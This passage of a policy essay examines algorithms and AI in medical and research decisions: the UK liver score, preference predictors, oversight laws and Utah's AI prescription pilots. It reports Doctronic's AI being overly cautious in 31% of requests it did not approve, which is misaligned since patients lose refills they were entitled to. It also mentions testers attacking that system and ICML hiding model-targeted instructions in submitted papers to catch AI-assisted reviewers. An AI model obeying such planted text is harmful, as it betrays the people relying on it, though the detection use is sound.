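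The formula makes two predictions for each patient. M1 is how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and M2 is how long they would survive with the liver on offer. Both count only the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as M2 − M1, and the patient with the highest score comes first. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood tests, and six about the donor. It is a set of statistical regressions, much simpler than a language model.

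The five-year limit can reverse the ranking of two patients. Suppose a woman of 30 would live 3 years without a transplant and 33 years with one, while a man of 65 would live 1 year without and 13 with. The transplant would give her 30 more years and him 12. But if the formula counts only the first five years, she gains 5 − 3 = 2 and he gains 5 − 1 = 4, so he gets the liver.

Researchers showed the same effect in 2024 by applying the score to data from 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The table gives the median in each age group, so the columns don't subtract exactly.

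| Predicted by the formula, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant (M1) | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant (M2) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the usual measures of liver disease. An older patient could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while still too well to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to become urgently ill before they scored that high.

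M2, which estimates survival after a transplant, is almost the same for younger and older patients, because most people survive five years after a transplant whatever their age. The ranking therefore depends mainly on M1, which measures need. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out the irony that a system introduced to take account of benefit mostly measures need.

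### Who noticed, and what changed

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned officials that the five-year limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger people, who would also lose careers and the chance of a family while they waited. The developers had chosen five years because they lacked data for longer periods.

The public heard about the formula in 2023. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found out by accident that it would decide her place in the queue. Narayanan and colleagues, citing a Financial Times investigation, report that her own liver doctors knew little about it, no doctor could override it, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually worked out how it treated her age by trying a web calculator built by a surgeon.

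BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Before 2018, the gap for patients aged 26 to 39 had been about 40 days. NHS Blood and Transplant defended the scheme, saying it had to stop people dying on the list, where 69 had died the year before. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said any change that favoured one group would disadvantage another.

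There is a respectable case for treating the people closest to death first. A lifetime horizon would also disadvantage some patients, since a healthy 65-year-old might never reach the top of the list, and it would depend on guesses about survival decades ahead. But nobody chose to give older patients priority for these reasons. The priority was a by-product of which data the developers had, and that is hard to defend.

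The evidence that the scheme saves lives is also more mixed than its defenders imply. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it has saved more lives than the old system, but they suspect the move from regional to national matching may explain part of the gain. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10 to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation the formula caused.

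Besides its problem with age, the formula produced results that made no medical sense, according to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023). It predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the list than otherwise identical patients without it, and for three years it rarely offered livers to those with cancer. One likely cause is that the developers had built separate models for the two groups from different sets of patients. Few doctors would have misjudged these patients this way at the bedside, but the error was hard to spot in the formula until researchers ran simulated patients through it.

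NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the formula in October 2022, after its own simulations had indicated that cancer patients would get fairer access. In May 2023, for most patients, it stopped counting whether they were already in hospital. Both changes left the five-year limit in place.

A formal review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), a response from a charity for people with a disease that scars the bile ducts, describes the draft recommendations. The reviewers wanted the scheme to stop using age without adjustment and to add an appeals process and a calculator that would let people see their scores. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who had exposed the cancer error, would co-lead its implementation. A month earlier, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics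 and Clinical Research* (2025), statisticians were still examining what the recommendations would do, and age was still in the policy that took effect that October, more than ten years after the patient group's warning.

A surgeon still decides whether to accept each liver offered under the scheme, but doctors don't choose which patient comes first. A refused liver goes to the next name on the list, so the surgeon cannot pass it to another patient who seems more deserving.

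Doctors still choose who receives many of the livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because these livers go to a transplant centre rather than to a named patient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members, since doctors can help people whom the formula disadvantages. But it also makes a patient's chances depend partly on which hospital is treating them and how its doctors judge the case, and a national formula was supposed to end that sort of unfairness.

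### What the score leaves out

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for the scheme to count quality of life as well as survival. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned to end their life if things got any worse while they waited. Another itched so constantly that they could hardly sleep. Neither kind of suffering raises the score unless it also makes death more likely.

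Counting quality of life can push disabled people down the list if planners assume that extra years are worth less to them. The charities' request avoids most of this risk because it asks the scheme to consider how bad life is while a patient waits. That would raise the priority of people who are suffering without lowering anyone's priority because of the life they would have afterwards. But suffering is hard to measure, since there are few validated tools for comparing an unbearable itch with constant exhaustion, and patients would have a reason to exaggerate.

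Planners could also add predictions about patients' behaviour. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers such forecasts, which might help direct livers to the people who would benefit most. A forecast that someone will start drinking again might be accurate on average, but it would penalise a patient who would have stayed sober, because of what similar people had done. More accurate software would penalise fewer such patients, but it would not settle whether the practice is fair.

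### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States had a similar problem with a program that picked out patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a misleading guide to need. Although sick people generally use more care, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care.

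The program therefore ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program didn't use race as an input, so deleting race would not have reduced the bias. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

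The program predicted cost accurately, so a doctor who checked its forecasts would have found little wrong. Somebody had chosen the wrong thing for it to predict. The American error was easier to correct than the British one because almost everyone agrees that the sickest patients should get the help, while reasonable people disagree about how much a patient's age should matter.

Publishing the target and the time horizon would let outsiders catch such errors sooner. Abouna reported that Balestrero has since made a similar call for transparency in automated decisions, so that responsibility can be traced from developers to the organisations that use their systems. But transparency would not have been enough in the liver case, because the patient group understood the formula in 2015 and had no power to change it.

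### Predicting what a patient would want

The man with dementia can no longer say whether he wants the ventilator. Most people never write down their wishes for such a situation, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that those who do often don't cover the problem that arises. Doctors then usually turn to a relative. In many countries the relative has to apply substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains as choosing what the patient would have chosen, even if the relative would prefer something else.

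Relatives often guess wrong about what treatment a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined illnesses and relatives separately predicted their answers. The relatives were right 68% of the time. Many also find the task very distressing, because a mistake could lead to the patient's death or prolong a life the patient would have wanted to end.

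In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their circumstances, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various medical situations.
2. A model learns which characteristics, such as age, education or religion, go with which preferences.
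3. When a patient can't decide, doctors enter the patient's characteristics, and the model estimates how likely that person is to want each treatment.

A group led by Brian Earp proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They suggested training a language model further on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and past medical decisions, so that it would answer as the patient might have.

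An accuracy figure for either version could be misleading. If 75 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator, a program that always predicts refusal is right 75% of the time. That beats the relatives' 68%, but the program is wrong about every patient who would accept one. A daughter who is right less often might still recognise that her father was one of those patients. A predictor is worth using only if it does well with patients whose wishes are unusual.

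Patients' preferences can also change, which would make them harder for AI to predict. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways. It argues that AI may still prove more reliable than relatives, whom it considers no better than chance. That judgment of relatives is harsher than the pooled figure suggests, and the article concedes that research has not yet established how AI's predictions compare with theirs.

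The closest recent test, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), concerns patients who can still speak. It gave four language models clinical cases with or without a statement of what the patient cared about, such as quality of life over length of life. Each model had to rate how aggressive its recommended treatment was from 1 to 5 and report whether the patient's values had influenced the recommendation. The rating is the more useful measure because a model can report that it considered a wish and still recommend the same treatment. This design could reveal a model that ignores stated wishes, but it doesn't test whether a model can guess unstated ones.

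### Would a correct guess respect the patient?

Some critics object that a prediction is not a choice. Even if the program's prediction that the man would refuse the ventilator is correct, he hasn't refused it, and acting on the prediction may treat him as a data point. But he can't choose now, whoever decides for him. His daughter is also guessing, and most people accept her guess as a way of respecting him. If respecting him means doing what he would have wanted, better evidence about his wishes makes that easier.

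The objection is stronger against the original predictor than against the personalised one. If the model predicts refusal because the man is old, widowed and went to university, it has used none of his reasons. He may have long disagreed with people like himself. A daughter can say that he refused a feeding tube for his wife and never regretted it, which explains the choice in terms he would recognise.

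A model trained on his emails might pick up that story too. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) replies with a dilemma. If the emails show what he wanted, the family can read them, with more context than the model would preserve. If the emails don't show it, the model will still write something plausible in his voice, based at best on what other people tend to want.

This is a serious problem, though perhaps not for every patient. Someone may have left hundreds of small remarks about pain, independence and hospitals, none decisive alone, and a family at a bedside has no time to read 20 years of messages. A program could find the relevant passages and show them to the family, who would judge what they meant. That would be safer than a program that imitates the patient, because the family could check the evidence and argue about it, while an imitation might end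 the argument simply because it sounded like the patient.

People could settle part of the problem in advance by saying whether they would want such a program, what it could read and whether it could overrule their family. Someone who trusts its predictions more than a relative's judgment should be free to say so. This is impossible for young children, since they have never had settled views about treatment for anyone to reconstruct.

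For now, a prediction seems reasonable as one more piece of evidence for the family and doctors, especially when the patient has no close relatives. It shouldn't settle a decision to withhold treatment that could save the patient's life, because nobody has shown that it identifies the exceptions.

### When people prefer the machine's advice

Language models can also give moral advice directly, and people tend to like it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared moral judgements written by GPT-4 with judgements written by people, without being told the source of either. They rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness and intelligence. When told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, they identified it more often than they would have by chance.

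*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These findings make it hard to argue that AI's moral advice is obviously shallow. They also suggest that a worried family could get a clear account of the considerations at night, when no ethicist is available. But participants judged only how the advice read, and nobody tested how it turned out in practice. Clinical notes in Kenya were a weak measure of care for the same reason. A balanced, fluent answer can score well because it offends no one, and a majority can prefer bad advice. The dilemmas were also mostly about everyday life, where the reader already knew the whole story.

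*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier et al., 2022) describes a prototype that weighed the patient's autonomy, the good a treatment would do and the harm it might cause. Its recommendations usually matched the solutions that human ethicists had given to the same medical cases. This is useful evidence that the program isn't eccentric, but the test can't show that the program is better than the ethicists, because every departure from their view counts as an error.

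A hospital ethics committee also learns things that a written case leaves out. When it discusses the man with dementia, a nurse may mention that he pulls out every tube, and the son may admit that he feels guilty about not visiting. The committee often has to find out what the disagreement is about before it can give advice. A model could help by listing questions that the members have forgotten to ask. But if it drafts the recommendation before they meet, they may debate the draft's wording instead, and facts the model wasn't given will stay out of the discussion.

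Committees also have faults. They can be slow, a senior doctor may dominate them, and many small hospitals have no trained ethicist. A fair test would randomly assign real disputes to a committee with or without AI, then ask patients, families and staff months later whether they felt heard and still thought the decision was right. This would come closer to measuring whether committees serve their purpose, though it would not prove which decisions were correct either.

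### Can someone accept the warning and reject Catholic bioethics?

Balestrero's warning included bioethics, where the Church holds positions that many people reject, including some Catholics. It teaches that human embryos must be treated as persons from conception, and so opposes abortion, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and research that destroys embryos, as it set out in *Dignitas Personae* (2008). In *Samaritanus Bonus* (2020) it condemned euthanasia and assisted suicide, even for a competent adult who asks for them. But it allows patients to refuse treatment out of proportion to any benefit, so the man's daughter could argue against the ventilator on Catholic grounds.

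The case against letting a machine make ethical decisions about patients doesn't depend on the Church's views about which decisions are right. Some IVF clinics use software to help rank embryos. The Church objects to selecting embryos at all, and would object just as much if an embryologist ranked them by eye. Someone who sees nothing wrong with IVF could still insist that the parents and their doctor make the final choice, because the ranking may reflect values they don't share. Likewise, a supporter of legal assisted dying might be horrified by a program that approved the requests.

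How far the warning extends depends on the reasons for it. Suppose a competent woman with cancer tells her doctor to follow whatever the program recommends, because she trusts it and finds the decision unbearable. Someone who supports the warning because people's lives are their own should probably respect her request, provided she understands it and can change her mind. The Vatican's rule that treatment decisions should never be delegated to AI has no exception for patients who ask. So a secular supporter of the warning and a Catholic one could give the doctor opposite instructions.

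They might also disagree about what a predictor should be allowed to output. If it predicted that an unconscious patient would have wanted euthanasia, a Catholic hospital would refuse to act on the prediction, just as it would refuse the same request from a conscious patient. This is consistent, but it means the hospital does not base its decisions on the patient's wishes alone.

The lesson of the liver score applies to Catholic institutions as well. A Catholic hospital could set up its advice software to omit options the Church forbids, and patients might take the remaining list for neutral medical advice. The hospital would be making a moral choice through a technical setting, and it should tell its patients so.

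## Where does the law require a human to decide?

Few laws require a person to make a particular decision. The clearest examples are American state laws on narrow subjects, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. European law mostly requires that a person be able to intervene, or gives people a right to have a decision reviewed. Scientists may let AI make most research decisions, as long as a person takes responsibility for the published paper. Utah has suspended some rules so that AI can renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, start new ones.

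### Decisions that only a person may make

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Insurers can still let software approve claims, which makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money rather than depriving a patient of treatment, as a wrong refusal can.

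A signature alone would be a weak safeguard. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna, working from a program's output, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and described the process as a way to speed up routine payments. SB 1120 improves on a bare signature by listing what the doctor must consider, but it sets no minimum time for the review. Patients can't easily find out how long anyone spent on a refusal.

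Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes it as one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making. Licensed therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

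Of these laws, the Illinois act comes closest to the Vatican's rule that doctors should never delegate treatment decisions. Like the Vatican, Illinois protects the relationship as well as the decision, since it bars AI from therapy conversations. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material. It also does little for people who confide in a general chatbot not marketed as therapy, who may be the ones with no therapist to turn to.

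### Someone who can step in

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the hospital or other user to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

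None of this requires a person to approve each output. An automatic insulin pump that a nurse can override (level 3) could comply. The act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. EU lawmakers could therefore have required a human decision in medicine too, but chose not to.

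Article 14 doesn't yet bind medical AI. The original act would have applied it to medical devices from August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that to 2 August 2028. They agreed on an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for the act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage. In December 2025 the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the act where Article 14 applies directly. If that becomes law, the duty could reach hospitals even later, through the rules on devices.

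The act affects research even less, because it exempts AI built solely for scientific research and development. Choosing a hypothesis or a compound isn't on its high-risk list anyway.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Congress exempted certain decision-support programs in 2016. Among other conditions, an exempt program must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the program. The FDA loosened its guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules against a program merely for offering a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images or advise patients directly.

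Federal device law contains no general rule that a human must decide. Human review here is a way for a company to avoid regulation. A company can instead submit its product to the FDA and sell AI that works alone. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist reading them.

The World Health Organization's guidance is broader but not legally binding. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) states that "humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". "Control" is as ambiguous here as *controllo* was in Leo XIV's October speech.

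### A right to a human review

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually request human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits and generally need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

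Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a hospital triage score that staff almost always follow might count as the decision, even if a nurse has to click "accept". The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

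A right of review helps only people who know that a program made the decision and have time to object. Sarah Meredith learned about the UK's liver formula by accident, and someone waiting for a transplant may die before a dispute is resolved.

### Research: who signs and who reviews

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, doesn't allow AI to be listed as an author because it cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. This reasoning is a secular version of the Church's view that only persons can answer for what they decide. Authors must also disclose how they used AI. But these rules concern the finished paper, so scientists could let an AI agent choose the hypothesis, run the experiments and discard the failures, then publish the results if they disclosed this and vouched for them.

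Funders have stricter rules for reviewers. Since June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, adopted a similar ban in 2024. Their main concern is confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes an application into a chatbot may be sharing someone's unpublished ideas. A secure system would remove that concern, and the funders would then have to decide whether they also object to AI judging applications. Since September 2025, the NIH has also refused applications that AI has substantially developed and limited each researcher to six applications a year.

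These rules are hard to enforce. In March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning announced that it had rejected 497 papers because reviewers linked to them had used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers under review that a model would follow but a human reader would miss. This method catches reviewers who paste a whole paper into a model, but not those who use AI more carefully.

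Research on people is different. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code, requires a research ethics committee to approve a study before it begins, and many countries have made such approval compulsory for drug trials. AI can select the drug, but people must still approve the trial before anyone takes it. The law mostly doesn't restrict the choice of experiments unless it could hurt someone.

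### Utah's experiment with AI prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can set aside a state rule for a company that wants to test an AI product if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

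The first medical pilot began in mid-December 2025 (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October despite its title. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It may not prescribe new drugs, change doses or handle controlled substances.

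A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Doctronic argues that this will help people who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment, in a state where all but five counties have areas short of primary care doctors.

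Under the original agreement, a doctor would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review every renewal after the AI had issued it. From then on, doctors would check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it went live. The state refused a day later. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That was a fair defence of the first phase, but the board was worried about the later phases, in which the AI was to authorise renewals by itself. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) made the same objection, warning that human review would become "episodic rather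 than continuous".

The state tightened the pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions of its own before the AI can renew prescriptions in that group directly. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The board now has a working group that reviews new proposals.

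### What the renewal pilot has found

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two supported the AI 97% of the time. Doctors considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the requests it did not approve.

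By these figures, in about two of every 100 requests the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor accepted on the information it had gathered. A doctor can stop those renewals during the first phase, but in the last phase most of them would go straight to the pharmacy. They may be fairly harmless, since an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". However, outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately attacked the system.

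Utah officials told the medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that the doctors reviewing the AI agreed with it as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and agreement doesn't show how patients fared. The state had ordered an independent evaluation and acknowledged that it lacked robust evidence of any benefit. Seven months into the pilot, every renewal still needed a doctor's approval.

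The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objects that renewals are often less routine than they look. A request for more pills may give a doctor the chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. Doctronic's questions could pick up some of these cases, but only if the patient knows what to report. The health workers' notes in Kano had the same weakness. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. Officials later told the board they had improved the records requirements.

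### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI assesses new patients and chooses their treatment. Adults in Utah pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. The AI may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin or azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer some patients, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne, and it may not prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects.

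ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. The table lists these stages beside Doctronic's and adds the level of delegation.

| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's new prescriptions | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A doctor approves each one beforehand | Two doctors independently approve each one for the first 100 patients | 2 |
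| Second | The AI renews; a doctor reviews every case afterwards | The AI prescribes, for up to 500 patients; a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 3 |
| Third | The AI renews; doctors review 5 to 10% each month | The AI prescribes; doctors review 10% each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | 3 on paper, close to 4 for cases outside the sample |

The second stage is a weak form of level 3. A nurse can override an insulin pump before the dose goes in, but a doctor who reviews an acne prescription on Friday may find that the patient has used the cream since Monday. The delay hardly matters with a cream, because the patient can stop, but it would matter far more with a drug that could cause a bleed or a dangerous heart rhythm within days.

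Nolla can move to the next stage only with the state's written approval, 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third could not begin before 28 December 2026. After a serious adverse event, a doctor would again have to approve every prescription.

Those targets suit acne better than they would suit riskier treatments. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6%. Nobody expects an acne cream to do serious harm that often, but the same test would reveal little about a blood thinner. Sampling has a similar limit. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing an error that affects one patient, but an 88% chance of including at least one case if the error affects 20. Monthly checks are therefore likely to catch a recurring fault but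 may not protect a patient with an unusual problem.

Utah's office is sensibly less willing to test a product the worse a mistake would be and the harder it would be to undo. Leo XIV's rule about irreversible decisions supports the same caution. But the range of pilots is growing quickly. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric drugs, with agreement targets of 98% and then 99%. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported that three more pilots approved by October could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

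### The supervisor who takes the blame

All these rules assume that a person told to supervise a machine can do it. Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, as the clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria did. In Green's view, the policies do harm because they make a flawed system look safe and let the agency that bought it blame the staff who use it.

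In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named this shifting of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that in an automated system the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation they didn't understand. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

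A pharmacist who must approve 200 drafts an hour has 18 seconds for each. If one of them kills a patient, the pharmacist will have signed it. One argument for requiring signatures is that they give the pharmacist a strong reason to complain about the workload and give a court someone to question. This holds where staff can slow down or refuse without risking their jobs, so the AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority matters as much as its requirement that they have training.

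Utah has tried to settle who is responsible for AI prescriptions. Every AI prescription goes out under a licensed doctor's name, patients keep their right to sue, and companies must carry insurance or set aside money for claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Doctronic's original agreement also promises that the licensing division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled. This spares the doctor some of the unfairness Elish described, but it is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". A patient who sees a doctor's name on the label may reasonably assume that the doctor considered the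 prescription.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and let the public review both. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance suggests holding everyone involved in developing and deploying a system collectively responsible, so that an injured patient doesn't have to find the one person at fault.

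Other measures change the supervisor's task. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their answer before showing its own. Participants disliked the versions that helped most, so a hospital might struggle to keep them switched on. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to check that screeners are still paying attention.

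Utah needs something similar because its main test is how often doctors agree with the AI. A doctor who approves everything without reading it always agrees, so a 95% or 99% target can reward the inattention Green warned about. The state could require doctors to write their own prescription for some patients before seeing the AI's. It could also add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first stage, where a second check could stop them from reaching a pharmacy. If a company's doctors approved them, the state could refuse to let the company advance.

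## What can a Holy See warning change at the UN?

The Holy See can put a concern on record at the UN and suggest wording to governments, but only member states can put that wording in a resolution. In April 2026 the commission that Balestrero addressed adopted two resolutions, and neither deals with who should make scientific or medical decisions. By November, the UN Secretary-General and several governments were calling for people to keep control of AI. They were mostly concerned with weapons and the most powerful AI systems, and there is little sign that the April warning prompted their calls.

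### The Secretary-General's report

Delegates to the April session had a report on its theme from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The report, *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2026), came out ten weeks before the session and contains advice for policymakers in developing countries. Seventeen governments contributed material to it.

Guterres divides research and development into four stages: finding an idea, building the basic science, making a prototype and bringing a product to market. He thinks AI can speed up all four. It can search the literature, find patterns in data, suggest ideas worth testing and replace some expensive experiments with simulations. In the life sciences, he credits it with faster drug discovery and more precise diagnosis and treatment.

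He describes AI as a complement to "human-led scientific inquiry", but that description was already becoming outdated, as GPT-5's work in Ginkgo's robotic laboratory showed the same month.

The technical risks he names are poor data, systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and results that other scientists can't reproduce. Errors in such results can spread to every later study that relies on them. The ethical risks are convincing but false science, help for amateurs who want to make biological hazards, leaks of private data, and the loss of human skills.

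Deskilling comes closest to Balestrero's concern. Guterres fears that young scientists who rely on AI will become "less capable of critically evaluating artificial intelligence outputs". A laboratory could then keep a person in charge of every decision and still have nobody able to spot a bad one. This supports the broad reading of the April warning, under which it is not enough for a person to sign off on what an AI decides.

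Guterres discusses delegation only for governments that use AI to make policy, writing that they need oversight to determine which tasks they can delegate. He does not ask the same of hospitals or laboratories, although he calls for rules on how people use AI when making decisions.

His 14 recommendations are mainly about building capacity. He encourages developing countries to write national AI strategies, test products under relaxed rules, update patent law, train specialists and build good datasets. He asks the international community to share research and tools and to align ethical guidelines for AI in research. None of the recommendations addresses deskilling, though he repeats that risk in his conclusion.

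The UN system already had a text much closer to Balestrero's warning. Guterres recommends the ethical framework of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), member states agreed that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The recommendation isn't binding, and "as a rule" allows exceptions. But a delegate who wanted the commission to act on the Holy See's concern could have quoted wording that most governments had already accepted.

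### What the commission adopted

On 24 April the commission adopted a resolution on science and technology and another on the information society. The first contains 24 suggestions for governments, 14 for the commission itself and four for UNCTAD. In its preamble, which makes no recommendations, the commission stresses the importance of "ethical, safe and inclusive" AI. The commission also encourages governments to ensure that people use new technologies ethically and responsibly, and gives itself the task of raising awareness of the risks and reducing them. None of these provisions would prevent a government from letting software choose patients' treatments.

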